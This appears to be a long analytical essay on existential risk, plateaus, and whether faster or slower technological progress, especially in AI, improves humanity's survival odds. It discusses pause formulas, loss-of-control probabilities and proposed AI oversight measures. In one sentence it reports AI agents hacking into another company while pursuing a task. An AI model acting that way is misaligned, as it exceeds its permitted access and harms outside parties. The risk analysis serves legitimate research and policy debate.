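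(1 − r) ÷ r centuries

If the risk is 20% a century, civilisation can expect to last four centuries. Now suppose people remove all of this century's risk but cannot change any later risk. Civilisation is then certain to survive this century and can expect another four after it, so preventing every catastrophe for a hundred years raises its expected survival from four centuries to five.

Removing this century's risk adds one century to the expected future, whatever the level of risk. With a risk of 0.1% a century, for example, the expected future grows from 999 centuries to 1,000. Lowering the risk in every century would add more, but even a permanent 90% cut, from 20% to 2%, would add only 45 centuries.

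The result is very different if the danger is temporary. Suppose the risk is 20% in each of the first two centuries and 0.01% per century after that. Humanity has a 64% chance of surviving the dangerous period, and can then expect another 9,999 centuries. The expected future is about 6,400 centuries, and removing all of this century's risk adds about 1,600 more.

This table, worked out from Thorstad's formula, gives the expected number of centuries when the early risk is 20% a century.

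| Later risk per century | Two dangerous centuries | Ten | Fifty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 65 | 14 | 4 |
| 0.1% | 641 | 111 | 4 |
| 0.01% | 6,401 | 1,077 | 4 |

So the value of reaching a plateau depends on how safe it is and how soon people get there. A plateau with a 1% risk each century would sound safe to anyone living on it, but on these figures it is worth only a hundredth as much as one with a 0.01% risk. The total risk on the safer plateau is slightly below the limit on natural risk estimated from the record of *Homo*, so human-made risk would have to disappear almost completely.

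Thorstad concludes that a high estimate of today's risk weakens the argument for putting survival first, unless there is good reason to expect the risk to fall soon. This is a serious problem for anyone who justifies a focus on survival by pointing to millions of safe years ahead. But the argument doesn't require confidence that those years will come. Someone who gives the two-century case a 10% chance and permanent danger a 90% chance should expect a future of about 640 centuries on average. Almost all of that average comes from the 10% case, so it will not persuade people who distrust calculations that depend on unlikely outcomes.

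### Reasons to expect lasting safety

Sagan and Ord think humanity's power has grown faster than its wisdom, and that wisdom may catch up. Ord hopes for "civilisational virtues" such as patience, prudence and unity, which humanity might acquire even if individuals stay much the same. Thorstad replies that neither writer explains why this should happen soon, or how it would reduce the risk enough. Some countries already contain over 5% of the world's people, so a government of all humanity would have at most 20 times as many citizens to protect as theirs do, and he doubts this could motivate a big enough effort. He also thinks voters would reject a government much more patient than they are.

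The calculation about unity seems too pessimistic. A world government would care about more people, and it would also end the rivalry between great powers, which is a large part of the danger. However, it would not stop a small group from making a plague. Thorstad's complaint that the appeal to wisdom lacks detail is also fair.

Better protective technology could also make civilisation safer. Vaccines, cheap protective equipment and early detection could make engineered diseases much less dangerous, and richer societies may be willing to spend more on them. Thorstad points out that protection can bring risks of its own. A machine that can push asteroids away from the Earth could also push them towards it, and Ord thinks this could be the greater danger. Countries also have a reason to let others pay for global safety.

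A plateau would help defenders because dangerous inventions would stop arriving while people kept improving their stockpiles, training and emergency plans. Whether that is enough depends on the technologies that exist when progress stops. An early plateau might begin after people have learned to engineer plagues but before they have learned to stop them.

Settling other planets would protect humanity from a disaster that destroyed only one of them. Sagan thought every surviving civilisation would have to do this, and the astronomer Milan Ćirković has argued that it is the only way to survive in the long run. Thorstad agrees that it would help against asteroids and supervolcanoes. But Ord puts natural risk at one in 10,000 a century, compared with one in six for all risks combined. A hostile AI or a group that had engineered a plague might well reach Mars too.

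The benefit of extra planets depends on whether disasters strike them separately. Suppose each world faces a 20% risk of destruction every century, and a quarter of this risk comes from dangers that would reach every world at once. With ten worlds, separate disasters would almost never destroy them all in the same century, but the shared dangers would still leave a 5% risk per century of losing every world. Some writers also think that settlement would create new dangers, such as wars between planets.

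Settlements many light years apart would be much safer, since nothing travels faster than light and a warning could arrive years before the danger. Thorstad objects that such settlements are thousands of years away. If the risk is 20% a century, humanity has only about a one-in-70,000 chance of lasting the 50 centuries that settlement might take, compared with 61% if the risk is 1%. Replying to Thorstad in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, Rendall (2024) agrees that humanity probably needs a "real game-changer" to survive in the long run. Distant settlements could be one, but only for a civilisation that was already fairly safe.

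Advanced AI could provide safety much sooner, by watching for threats and running lasting institutions. Bostrom has suggested that AI might put civilisation under the control of a single body able to manage existential risks. Thorstad leaves AI aside as too large a subject for one paper, so his objections do not rule out this possibility. For people who expect powerful AI this century, the prospect of AI providing safety is probably the strongest reason to think the time of perils will be short.

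But AI is also one of the largest dangers in many of the estimates, so it would protect people only after they had survived building it. They can't yet reliably control the systems they have. This summer, according to the L.A. Times, about 700 AI agents inside OpenAI hacked into another company while trying to solve a problem.

### The urn and the vulnerable world

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that destroys the civilisation that invents it. The paper hypothesises that continued technological development will eventually give people capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless they change how the world is governed.

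Bostrom calls the present arrangement the "semi-anarchic default condition". Governments cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that nearly everyone condemns. No world authority can reliably solve problems that need every country to cooperate. People have such varied motives that at least a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too.

He describes several ways in which a world like this could be vulnerable:

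- **Easy destruction.** Individuals can cause mass destruction cheaply. Nuclear weapons would have been like this if anyone could have made one at home.
- **Dangerous incentives for states.** A powerful country could gain by starting a devastating war, for instance because a surprise attack would destroy its rival's weapons before they could be used.
- **Small harms that add up.** Millions of people each have a reason to do something slightly harmful, as they would if the climate were far more sensitive to emissions than it is.
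- **Hidden danger.** A technology causes devastation by accident because nobody understood the risk.

Bostrom defines "devastation" as the death of at least 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. This threshold is much less severe than extinction, so a world could be vulnerable in his sense and still recover from every disaster.

Bostrom thinks two changes could stabilise such a world. The first is preventive policing good enough to stop almost anyone from carrying out a forbidden act, which would deal with destruction that is easy to cause. The second is global governance strong enough to settle conflicts between countries and make them cooperate, which would deal with wars and accumulating harms. Neither would help much against a danger nobody suspected, though a world authority could insist on more caution before risky experiments.

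Policing might have to be almost perfect. If one person in 100 million wanted to destroy civilisation and had the means, there would be about 80 such people in the world. To keep the chance of any of them succeeding below 1%, the police would need about a 99.99% chance of stopping each one. Bostrom describes an extreme system in which everybody wears a "freedom tag" that constantly records sound and video, and AI searches the recordings for suspicious behaviour.

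A civilisation on an early plateau would not discover the remaining technologies that could destroy it, but it would also not discover some of the defences. On a late plateau, if some destructive technology had no good defence, a civilisation would have to prevent anyone from using it for as long as the civilisation lasted.

### The danger of permanent tyranny

A government that could stop every secret attempt to build a weapon could probably also stop every attempt to replace that government. A world state would also have no foreign rivals, and AI might let it lock in its power. If it became tyrannical, the tyranny might never end, a danger Bostrom recognises.

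Suppose that civilisation has a 10% chance of extinction without worldwide surveillance, and that surveillance would remove this risk but bring a 20% chance of permanent tyranny. Surveillance would then be worthwhile only if a future under tyranny had at least half the value of a free one. Nobody knows the real probabilities, and the people with the most influence over the decision might be those who expected to govern.

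Liberal critics also doubt that such a state would make people safer. Different dangers have different remedies, and free researchers can look for many at once. Inspecting laboratories could make engineered diseases less likely, but so could better vaccines or stronger immune systems. A central authority would sometimes ban useful research by mistake, and under a world government nobody would be free to correct the error. Bans also restrict the most responsible people most. A ban on a cheaper way to enrich uranium, for example, would stop companies that make fuel for power stations but might not stop a government that wanted a bomb.

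These are good reasons to distrust total surveillance, but they don't refute the hypothesis. Nobody has shown that every dangerous technology has a remedy, or that free researchers would find it in time. The objections apply much less to narrow measures, such as controlling dangerous materials or screening orders for synthetic DNA, which don't require watching the whole population.

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) use "response risk" to mean the danger that efforts to prevent catastrophe do more harm than good. They argue that a small, unrepresentative group of scholars should not decide which risks are worth taking. They also doubt that most people share Bostrom's view that a permanent early plateau would be an existential catastrophe. Policymakers who did share it might accept great dangers to escape a plateau that most people would be happy to keep.

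### Slow decay and collapse

A plateau that began safely could become less safe very gradually. Suppose the hazard starts at one in a million a year. If it stayed constant, the civilisation would have a 37% chance of lasting a million years. If it instead grows by 0.1% a year because people slowly become careless, the chance of survival falls to 37% after about 6,900 years. No generation would notice much change, since the hazard would rise by less than 3% in 25 years.

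The geographer Jared Diamond calls this kind of slow decline "creeping normalcy". Bostrom explains that people may accept a change they would have resisted all at once if it comes in tiny steps, hidden among ordinary ups and downs. Safety work is especially vulnerable because years without an accident can make the precautions look unnecessary.

Institutions can also fail because they become too expensive. Joseph Tainter's *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988) argues that societies solve problems by becoming more complex, for example by adding officials, armies and infrastructure. The first such investments bring good returns, but later ones bring less and less. Eventually, a society that cannot simplify itself spends so much on upkeep that it has little left for emergencies. Tainter's best-known example is the western Roman Empire, which paid for its early growth with conquered wealth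 and later struggled to afford its army and administration.

This could be a particular problem on a plateau, where a society would have to fund each new layer of administration from an income that wasn't growing. But Tainter's theory doesn't show that complexity must always increase. A society might periodically simplify its laws and institutions, and it would face fewer new problems under steady conditions. The evidence also comes from past societies that had much less scientific knowledge than people have now.

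All known collapses have been local. When one society fell, others carried on and often preserved its knowledge. Bostrom thinks even a worldwide collapse would probably not be permanent, because it is hard to imagine one that people could survive but never recover from. However, each recovery might bring back the same dangerous technologies, and people would then have to survive the time of perils again.

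Suppose that a civilisation that reaches this dangerous stage has a 40% chance of becoming permanently secure, a 10% chance of extinction and a 50% chance of collapse, and that people recover from 90% of collapses. If the odds are the same each time, then

chance of eventual security = chance of security each time ÷ (1 − chance of collapse × chance of recovery)

This gives 0.4 ÷ (1 − 0.5 × 0.9), or about 73%. Immediately after a collapse, the chance is 65%, so although the collapse does terrible harm to the people living through it, it only modestly reduces humanity's long-term prospects.

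The odds may get worse after each collapse, though. The first civilisation uses up the coal and metal ores that are easiest to reach, and later ones may run short of phosphorus for fertiliser. If the chance of becoming secure halved after each collapse, and further collapses became correspondingly more likely, humanity would start with about a 54% chance of eventual security. A single collapse would cut that to 27%.

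These probabilities are invented, but they show why the number of recoveries may matter more than how long each one takes. They suggest another reason for Daly's policy of using resources slowly, since whatever one civilisation leaves in the ground could help the next one rebuild. But survivors who remembered the collapse might be more careful with dangerous technology, which would improve their odds.

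### Burning out or giving up growth

Michael Wong and Stuart Bartlett (2022) propose in *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening* that growth eventually forces every civilisation to choose between collapse and something like a plateau. They start from research on cities, which found that many measures of activity, such as output and innovation, rise faster than population. If a city's output more than doubles each time its population doubles, and the city uses the extra output to grow, its growth rate keeps rising.

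With a simple equation of this kind,

rate of growth in size ∝ size^β

where β is greater than 1, size becomes infinite after a limited time:

time to infinite size = 1 ÷ ((β − 1) × current percentage growth rate)

A typical value of β in research on cities is about 1.15. At that value, a society now growing by 2% a year would reach infinite size in about 330 years. That is impossible, so the society would run short of resources first, unless a major innovation changed the conditions and restarted the process. The society would then be larger and growing faster, so the next crisis would come sooner. If it were ten times larger and otherwise the same, that crisis would be due in about 240 years.

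Wong and Bartlett suggest that a civilisation connected across a whole planet behaves like one enormous city. It eventually needs major innovations faster than it can produce them, and it burns out. If its members see this coming, they may give up growth and aim for lasting stability and wellbeing, which Wong and Bartlett call "homeostatic awakening". Either outcome could explain why astronomers have found no sign of other civilisations, because those that burn out disappear and those that awaken don't want to spread through space.

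This is very speculative. Nobody has observed another civilisation, and a pattern found among human cities may not hold for a planet, let alone for all intelligent life. World population growth has slowed since the 1960s, contrary to what the equation predicts. The absence of visible aliens also has simpler explanations, such as intelligent life being extremely rare. The proposal can explain that absence only if nearly every civilisation collapses or stays at home, since even one that kept expanding might be visible from far away.

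Even if Wong and Bartlett are right about growth, a civilisation that gave it up could still have nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. Their hypothesis includes no estimate of how long such a civilisation would survive.

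## Does faster or slower progress make survival more likely?

A society that stops developing technology keeps its existing dangers, while one that continues also faces new ones. *Existential Risk and Growth* is the most detailed attempt to work out which is safer. Aschenbrenner wrote the first draft alone in 2019, arguing that faster growth would raise the risk at first but improve humanity's chances in the long run. He put it more bluntly in *The Risks of Stagnation (Article for Works in Progress)*: "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety". The later versions, which he wrote with Trammell, keep the main argument but add conditions that can reverse its conclusion.

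### Less time at each dangerous level

Suppose first that the hazard depends only on the level of technology, and that it is 0.2% a year at every level between today's and a much safer one. At the normal speed of progress, people will reach the safer level in 200 years, and their chance of surviving until then is 67%. At twice the speed, they will reach it in 100 years, and the chance rises to 82%. If progress stops on the way, the hazard stays at 0.2% a year, and they have a 14% chance of lasting 1,000 years and no chance of lasting forever.

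In general, cumulative risk is the sum, over all levels of technology, of

hazard at that level × time spent at that level

Speed changes only the time spent at each level, so faster progress lowers the total risk even if the next few levels are more dangerous than the present one. People living through the acceleration would see the hazard rise sooner and might think they had made a mistake, but they would also leave the dangerous levels sooner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its state in 1924. The hazard may have been lower then, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

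A permanent acceleration can even make otherwise impossible long-term survival possible. Suppose the annual risk of catastrophe starts at 0.1%. If it falls to a half of that level after one century, a third after two and so on, catastrophe is eventually certain. If faster progress makes it fall to a quarter after one century, a ninth after two and so on, civilisation has a 90% chance of lasting forever.

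If the hazard never falls far enough, catastrophe is certain at every speed, so faster progress can't lower the chance of surviving forever. But it can bring catastrophe much sooner. A civilisation that stopped at a hazard of one in a million a year would last a million years on average, while one that kept progressing to a permanent hazard of one in a thousand a year would last only a thousand. This difference matters to anyone who would be content with a very long plateau, but we'd miss it if we looked only at the chance of surviving forever.

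The result also requires all technology to advance together. If a laboratory produces one dangerous technology ten years early, but everything after it, including the remedy, arrives when it otherwise would have, people spend ten more years exposed to the danger.

### When rushing makes a step more dangerous

Now suppose the crossing includes one dangerous step, such as building a new kind of AI. The step carries a 10% risk at normal speed and a 30% risk at double speed. Overall survival is 60% at normal speed and 57% at double speed, so going faster is now slightly worse.

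The table extends this example to other speeds, assuming that each doubling of speed multiplies the step's cumulative risk by the same factor.

| Speed | Years to cross | Chance of surviving the wait | Risk of the step | Overall survival |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Half | 400 | 45% | 3% | 44% |
| Normal | 200 | 67% | 10% | 60% |
| A third faster | 150 | 74% | 16% | 62% |
| Double | 100 | 82% | 30% | 57% |
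| Four times | 50 | 90% | 70% | 27% |

The best speed here is about a third faster than normal. If the background hazard were 0.02% a year instead of 0.2%, the best speed would be a little over half the normal speed, because people would lose much less by waiting.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe this with an exponent, ζ (zeta). For a given set of steps and no change in safety policy,

cumulative transition risk ∝ speed^(ζ − 1)

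If each experiment carries a fixed risk however many others are under way, ζ is 1 and speed makes no difference to the total risk. Running ten such experiments in one year is as risky as running one a year for a decade. If experiments are more dangerous when they happen at the same time, ζ is above 1 and faster progress adds risk. ζ is about 2.8 in the table, but nobody has measured it for any real technology.

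Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that if the steps were the only danger, complete stagnation would be the safest choice. Slow progress would only postpone the later steps.

The paper's emphasis changed between versions. In the 2024 abstract, Trammell and Aschenbrenner concluded that acceleration typically increases risk only if policy fails badly or speed itself adds to the danger. In the December 2025 version, they look for the growth rate that minimises cumulative risk, which they think is typically above zero and may easily be high. Below that rate, faster growth makes people both richer and safer, but above it they have to choose between growing richer faster and being safer.

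This is a better way of putting the question, but it doesn't show whether the world is now moving too fast or too slowly. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), an article in a business newsletter, quotes the new text's claim that the safest rate can be finite but stays positive as long as there is any state risk, and concludes that slowing down is usually a mistake. That doesn't follow, because a positive rate can still be well below the present one.

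### When safety improves on its own clock

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also give a counterexample to their main result. Suppose

hazard = danger of current technology ÷ (1 + time)²

Technology gets steadily more dangerous, while policies and protective tools improve with time, whatever happens to other technology. If the danger grows with the square root of (1 + time), cumulative risk is 2 and the chance of surviving forever is 14%. If technology speeds up so that the danger grows as (1 + time)^1.5, cumulative risk is infinite and catastrophe is certain.

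If technology stops at its starting level, the same formula gives a cumulative risk of only 1, and the chance of lasting forever rises to 37%. Stopping is the safest option in this example because people keep getting better at living with the technology they have.

So the answer depends heavily on whether protection comes from technology or from time. Vaccines and disease detectors depend largely on technology, while treaties, trust between rival countries and experience in running dangerous machines may depend more on time, which a halt would provide. A society like Mill's, which stops expanding but keeps learning, could be much safer than one in which everything stops.

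### Why richer societies might buy more safety

So far, nobody in these examples has decided how much to spend on safety. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main model, a planner makes that decision for the whole world. If A is the most that people could consume with current technology and x is the fraction they actually consume, then

consumption = A × x

hazard ∝ A^α × x^β

The rest of A goes on safety, either as direct spending or as consumption that people give up by banning dangerous products. Technology makes the world more dangerous if x stays the same. But because β is larger than α, people can always lower the hazard by holding consumption constant and spending all the gains from growth on safety. If that didn't lower the hazard, they could survive only if consumption fell to zero.

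When people are poor, extra consumption is worth a lot to them, so the planner spends nothing on safety and the hazard rises as technology advances. Once they are rich, extra consumption is worth little and staying alive is worth more, so the planner starts spending on safety and the hazard eventually falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar curve that economists have proposed for pollution. It gives an economic reason to expect the time of perils to end, which Thorstad complained nobody had properly supplied. The prospect of faster growth also helps before the growth arrives, because people who expect a better future have more reason to protect it.

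Whether the hazard falls fast enough depends on γ, the number that sets how quickly extra consumption loses its value:

- If γ is above 1, the hazard eventually falls exponentially, and civilisation has some chance of lasting forever.
- If γ is exactly 1, the hazard falls only in proportion to 1 ÷ time, which is too slow.
- If γ is below 1, the hazard levels off above zero.

When γ is above 1, giving up 1% of consumption for safety reduces welfare by less and less as people get richer, while the value of the future it protects approaches a ceiling above zero. The planner therefore keeps spending more on safety. With logarithmic utility, giving up 1% always reduces welfare by the same amount, and the planner's willingness to pay for safety rises too slowly.

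Estimates of γ from working hours and happiness surveys were about 1 and 1.26, so this condition is uncomfortably close to failing. In the simulated example, γ is 1.5, technology grows by 2% a year and the current hazard is 0.1% a year. The hazard rises for about 25 more years and eventually falls by 0.4% a year, halving every 173 years. The chance of surviving from today onwards is about 65%. If γ were 1.26 and everything else stayed the same, the hazard would eventually halve about every 300 years.

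In the simulation, a sudden ten-year leap in technology raises the chance of survival by only 0.7 percentage points. The planner's spending raises it far more, but eventually shrinks the fraction of potential consumption that people keep by 1.2% a year. After 200 years at that rate, they would be giving up about nine-tenths of what they could consume, although their actual consumption would still be growing by 0.8% a year.

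The same equations can describe a plateau in living standards. Suppose people held consumption at today's level and spent all future growth on safety. With the simulation's values, the hazard would fall by 2% a year from 0.1%, so cumulative risk would be 0.05 and the chance of survival 95%. The planner chooses a different path because it discounts the future and wants more consumption. On these assumptions, the safest path combines growing technology with level consumption, which is close to what Mill proposed.

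In the model, a permanent plateau in technology rules out surviving forever, and so does growth that slows too much. With the simulation's values, technology would have to grow faster than the fifth power of time for the planner's path to have any chance of lasting forever. Expansion through space at a fixed speed would increase resources only with the cube of time.

Physical limits rule out endless growth, so long-term survival depends largely on how low the hazard gets before growth ends. If the hazard started at 0.1% a year and fell by 0.4% a year for 1,400 years, long enough for a trillionfold increase at 2% annual growth, it would reach about one in 270,000 a year. A plateau that began then and stayed at that hazard would last 270,000 years on average, compared with about a million years for a typical species.

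### Countries that race instead of planning together

The world has no such planner. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of the 2019 draft, Carl Shulman objected that the danger comes largely from rivalry. Countries at any level of consumption can fear falling behind or being conquered, and this fear leads them to spend money on war and dangerous technology. They could combine very low risk with high consumption if they solved their conflicts and understood the risks well, but getting richer may not help if they don't.

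In the 2024 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner respond to this kind of objection by limiting their claim. They say that if policy is not optimal, acceleration may help less or even do harm. But they argue that slowing down reduces cumulative risk only if the policy failure is bad enough, and lasts long enough, to outweigh the extra safety that growth would eventually bring. They also cite work in which Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley find present policy far from optimal, even by the standards of people who care little about the distant future.

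This answer is fair but limited, because we should expect severe and lasting policy failure from rival countries. A country with 5% of the world's people pays the full cost of its spending on global safety but, if it counts only its own citizens, gets a twentieth of the benefit. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Ord's estimate that, as of 2020, the world spent about $100 million a year specifically on reducing existential risk, roughly a millionth of world output. They rightly add that this leaves out regulation and spending with several purposes, but even a thousand times as much would be only about 0.1% of world output.

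*Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie 2026, draft) models the rivalry directly. If racing raises consumption, the competing teams eventually become rich enough to stop, much as the planner does, but they often take more risk on the way. Trust between the teams improves the outcome, and so does a large lead, since a team that is far ahead can be careful and still win. The finding that the teams eventually stop supports Trammell and Aschenbrenner, but it covers only races for wealth. A government that fears conquest may keep racing long after its citizens have enough.

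### How much extinction risk growth would justify

Even if faster progress raised the risk of extinction, people might accept some risk for its benefits. Charles Jones considers this trade-off in *The AI Dilemma* (2024). According to *AI acceleration*, an article in the newsletter Faster, Please!, he finds that people with a typical dislike of risk should be very cautious about AI, and that even infinite wealth might not justify the danger.

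The ceiling on utility explains how infinite wealth could be worth so little. Take γ = 2, so that u = b − 1/c, with b = 7 and present consumption c = 1. Utility is now 6 and can never exceed 7. If r is the risk of extinction and extinction has a value of zero, people should accept the gamble only if

(1 − r) × 7 ≥ 6

which means that r can be at most 1 in 7. These values make a year of life worth six times a year's consumption. That is close to the ratio of about five that Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite for the United States in 2019.

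The table compares this case with logarithmic utility that also starts at 6.

| Consumption rises | Largest acceptable risk, γ = 2 | Largest acceptable risk, γ = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 times | 8% | 10% |
| 10 times | 13% | 28% |
| 1,000 times | 14% | 54% |
| Without limit | 14% | Approaches 100% |

The difference is just as large if the danger comes a little at a time. Suppose each year of AI-driven growth raises consumption by 10% and brings a 1% hazard of extinction, and people can stop whenever they like and keep what they have gained. With γ = 1, they should continue for 40 years, until they are 55 times richer, and accept a 33% risk of extinction. With γ = 2, further growth stops being worth the danger after four and a half years, so they should plateau then, when they are 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk. This assumes that stopping is perfectly safe, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner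 reject.

The acceptable risk is higher if AI would also lengthen lives, as Jones found, because extra years don't lose their value as quickly as extra consumption does. If AI would double the years people have left, the good outcome is worth 14 instead of 7, and the acceptable risk in the first example rises from 14% to 57%.

A long future, by contrast, is a reason to accept less risk. The first example compares taking the risk with never getting the benefits. If people could instead get the same benefits safely by waiting 100 years, and civilisation would otherwise last a million years, they would lose one unit of utility a year for a century by waiting. On a view that counts future people equally, the largest risk worth taking to avoid that delay is about 1 in 70,000.

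Growiec and Prettner (2025) look at a wider range of outcomes from advanced AI, from explosive growth to extinction. Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian minister, describes their results in his lecture *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026). He reports that even a low probability of catastrophe can justify large spending on safety, and that under some assumptions a typical person would prefer that nobody developed such AI.

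Leigh also describes a later paper by Jones about how much to spend on reducing AI risk. Some versions of its model justify spending 1% of GDP a year even if future generations are given no weight, and the main version justifies more than 8%. People who care only about themselves and disagree about γ could therefore still agree that present spending is much too low.

Matt Clancy asks a similar question about science as a whole in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). He weighs its benefits for health and income against the danger that new biological knowledge will help somebody start an engineered pandemic. The benefits are clearly larger if he ignores the possibility that such a pandemic ends civilisation, but once he includes it, the answer depends on how much the distant future matters and whose forecasts he uses. The specialists and superforecasters in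 the Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament disagreed so much about extinction that his model can support either speeding science up or slowing it down.

### Delay and the people alive now

In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) defends faster AI development mainly because he expects it to bring people alive today better medicine, much greater prosperity and a wider choice of products. He points out that outside debates about AI, hardly anyone demands that a policy be justified by its effects over billions of years.

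On this view, delaying advanced AI does great harm. About 60 million people die each year, or roughly 0.7% of everyone alive. Suppose advanced AI would extend lives enormously, so that nearly all the benefit goes to people who live to see it. About 0.7% of people alive today would then miss that benefit because of a one-year delay. The delay would still be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than about 0.7 percentage points.

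This case for haste is much weaker than it first appears. If AI carries a 20% risk of extinction and an extra year of safety work would cut that risk by a tenth, or 2 percentage points, even people who care only about those alive today should wait. If the risk is 2%, cutting it by a tenth removes only 0.2 points, and they should go ahead. So Barnett's position requires believing either that the risk is fairly low or that another year of safety work would achieve little.

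In a 2026 paper, Bostrom considers the timing of superintelligence for existing people. A pause is worthwhile when the safety it gains exceeds the danger of waiting. He also considers development in several phases, where pausing near the end can be worth more than pausing at the beginning because researchers can learn more about safety from more advanced systems. This would favour moving quickly at first and slowing down later.

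### What a pause has to achieve

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, turns the value of waiting into a formula. If development later resumes exactly where it left off, a short pause changes cumulative risk by

reduction per month = (share of later hazard removed by a month's safety research × cumulative hazard still ahead) − hazard of waiting for a month

Much of the disagreement about speed comes from different assumptions about how much people would learn about safety during a pause and how much danger is still ahead. If they learn nothing, the pause only adds danger, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simplest model. If they learn a lot and most of the danger is still ahead, the pause helps. In the 200-year crossing with one dangerous step, cumulative risk at normal speed is about 0.5 and the hazard of waiting is 0.2% a year. A one-year pause at the start would therefore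 reduce total risk if that year's safety work removed more than 0.4% of all later hazard.

Gan applies the formula to a scenario based on judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The scenario begins when AI has fully automated software engineering and ends 18 months later, when AI outperforms top human experts at almost everything. In this scenario, the probability that people permanently lose control is 75% without any slowdown. A month of safety research at the usual effort reduces all later hazard by 8.3%.

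At the start of this period, a month's pause lowers cumulative risk by 0.117. The benefit shrinks as development continues, and after about month 16 a pause does more harm than good, because the current model is already dangerous and little development remains for new knowledge to make safer.

Under Gan's main assumptions, pausing immediately is best, but like Bostrom, Gan finds that a later pause can sometimes be better. If safety research becomes three times as productive during the 18 months, and half of what people learned at the start has become useless by the end, the best time for a year-long pause is about nine months in. Pausing then cuts the probability of catastrophe by 48 percentage points, only slightly more than the 45 from pausing at the start.

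Gan asks when a government can guarantee that the monthly hazard never exceeds a ceiling and that development never falls more than a year behind, so that no rival overtakes. In Gan's scenario, the last model's hazard would be about 57 times the ceiling without protection, so safety research must halve it nearly six times. Each halving takes at least 2.9 months even if researchers use every available chip, so the work takes at least 17 months or so of the 30 that the deadline allows. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can meet both limits.

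One policy that often works is to do only safety research for a year and then resume development. Computing power quadruples during that year, so the company can repeat its original development path with an eighth of its chips instead of half, and use the rest for more safety work. This policy works only if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. At 69%, there is still an 8% chance of catastrophe. Customers get no services for the first two years and lose 13% of the value of the first five years' services.

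These results depend on how much risk a month of safety research removes, which nobody has measured. Gan derives a value from the AI Futures Project's guesses about how well regulation would work. The 75% figure is also far higher than most estimates, although scaling down the hazard and the ceiling together leaves the productivity requirements unchanged. The model assumes that the company obeys the rules and that the danger ends when the last model is complete. If an advanced AI remained dangerous afterwards, a civilisation on a plateau would have to contain that danger for as long as the plateau lasted.

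### Advancing protection first

Both sides of this dispute support differential progress. Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that promoting vaccines while discouraging techniques for engineering diseases may reduce risk more than speeding up or slowing down all research. They support well-targeted safety measures that do little damage to progress in general. Leigh describes risk as a balance between dangerous capability and defensive capacity, and wants governments to change the mix of innovation because markets will not do it on their own. A company can sell a more powerful AI model, but much of the benefit from safety research goes to its rivals and to people not yet born.

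Leigh lists measures that would slow the growth of dangerous biological capabilities, including screening orders for synthetic DNA and securing laboratories. Leigh also lists measures that would strengthen defence, including monitoring wastewater, stockpiling supplies and developing vaccine methods that work for many diseases.

The same discovery can make people both safer and less safe. Better models of proteins help people design vaccines and also pathogens. Faster DNA synthesis helps medical researchers and would also help a terrorist. Leigh mentions a team that ordered fragments of DNA and assembled horsepox, a close relative of smallpox, for about $100,000 in roughly six months. Publishing research openly spreads knowledge that can be used for either purpose.

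Poor judgement would waste most of the benefit. Suppose half of all proposed projects are protective and half are dangerous, and each dangerous project adds as much risk as a protective one removes. If reviewers classify 60% of each kind correctly, six of every ten projects they approve will reduce the risk and four will increase it. The four dangerous projects cancel out four of the protective ones, so the net reduction per approved project is a fifth of what perfect judgement would achieve.

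But protective equipment, stockpiles and wastewater monitoring are much easier cases. They are hard to turn into weapons, and governments can pay for more of them without being able to classify every scientific paper. Crawford's doubt that anyone knows how to practise differential progress applies most strongly to basic research, where nobody can foresee the uses of a discovery, and much less to finished tools whose effects people already understand.

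AI safety research lies somewhere in between. Methods for making a model follow instructions also make it more useful to customers, which may encourage companies to build more powerful models. Gan's model leaves out this effect. If safety work also sped up the development of more capable AI, a pause would leave less time to develop protections before the next dangerous step.

### Attempts to slow AI

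Anyone who wants to slow progress has to get competitors to slow down too, and AI is now the main test of whether that is possible. Calls for a pause go back at least to an open letter from the Future of Life Institute in 2023. The proposals Gan examines are more specific. The AI Futures Project lists four:

- Companies temporarily stop improving their most advanced systems and use all their computing power to serve customers.
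- They reserve minimum shares of it, for example 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research.
- They do AI research only with models that are at least nine months old.
- Outside assessors keep each company's existential risk below a limit, for example 1% a month.

The last one controls the danger most directly, but it is also the hardest to enforce, because nobody can measure a monthly risk of catastrophe the way inspectors can count chips and check what they are doing. The example limit is also very loose, since three companies that each ran a 1% risk every month would together create about a 30% chance of catastrophe in a year.

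In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that slowing the growth of AI's abilities could give safety research and testing another year or two. He also argued that today's models have made such research far more productive than it was a few years ago. If he is right about productivity, the case for a pause is much stronger under Gan's formula.

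The news agency ANI reported that Amodei proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination across the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that his company would do the same. The two rivals are therefore cooperating on inspection, which would make it easier to check whether a company had slowed down, but neither promise requires any company to slow down.

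A country that slows down alone also has little time before its rivals catch up. The AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead, and that its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. The leader could therefore pause briefly without anyone else's agreement. A longer pause would require its rivals to pause too, and a plateau in technology would require them to keep their promise long after the people who made it had died.
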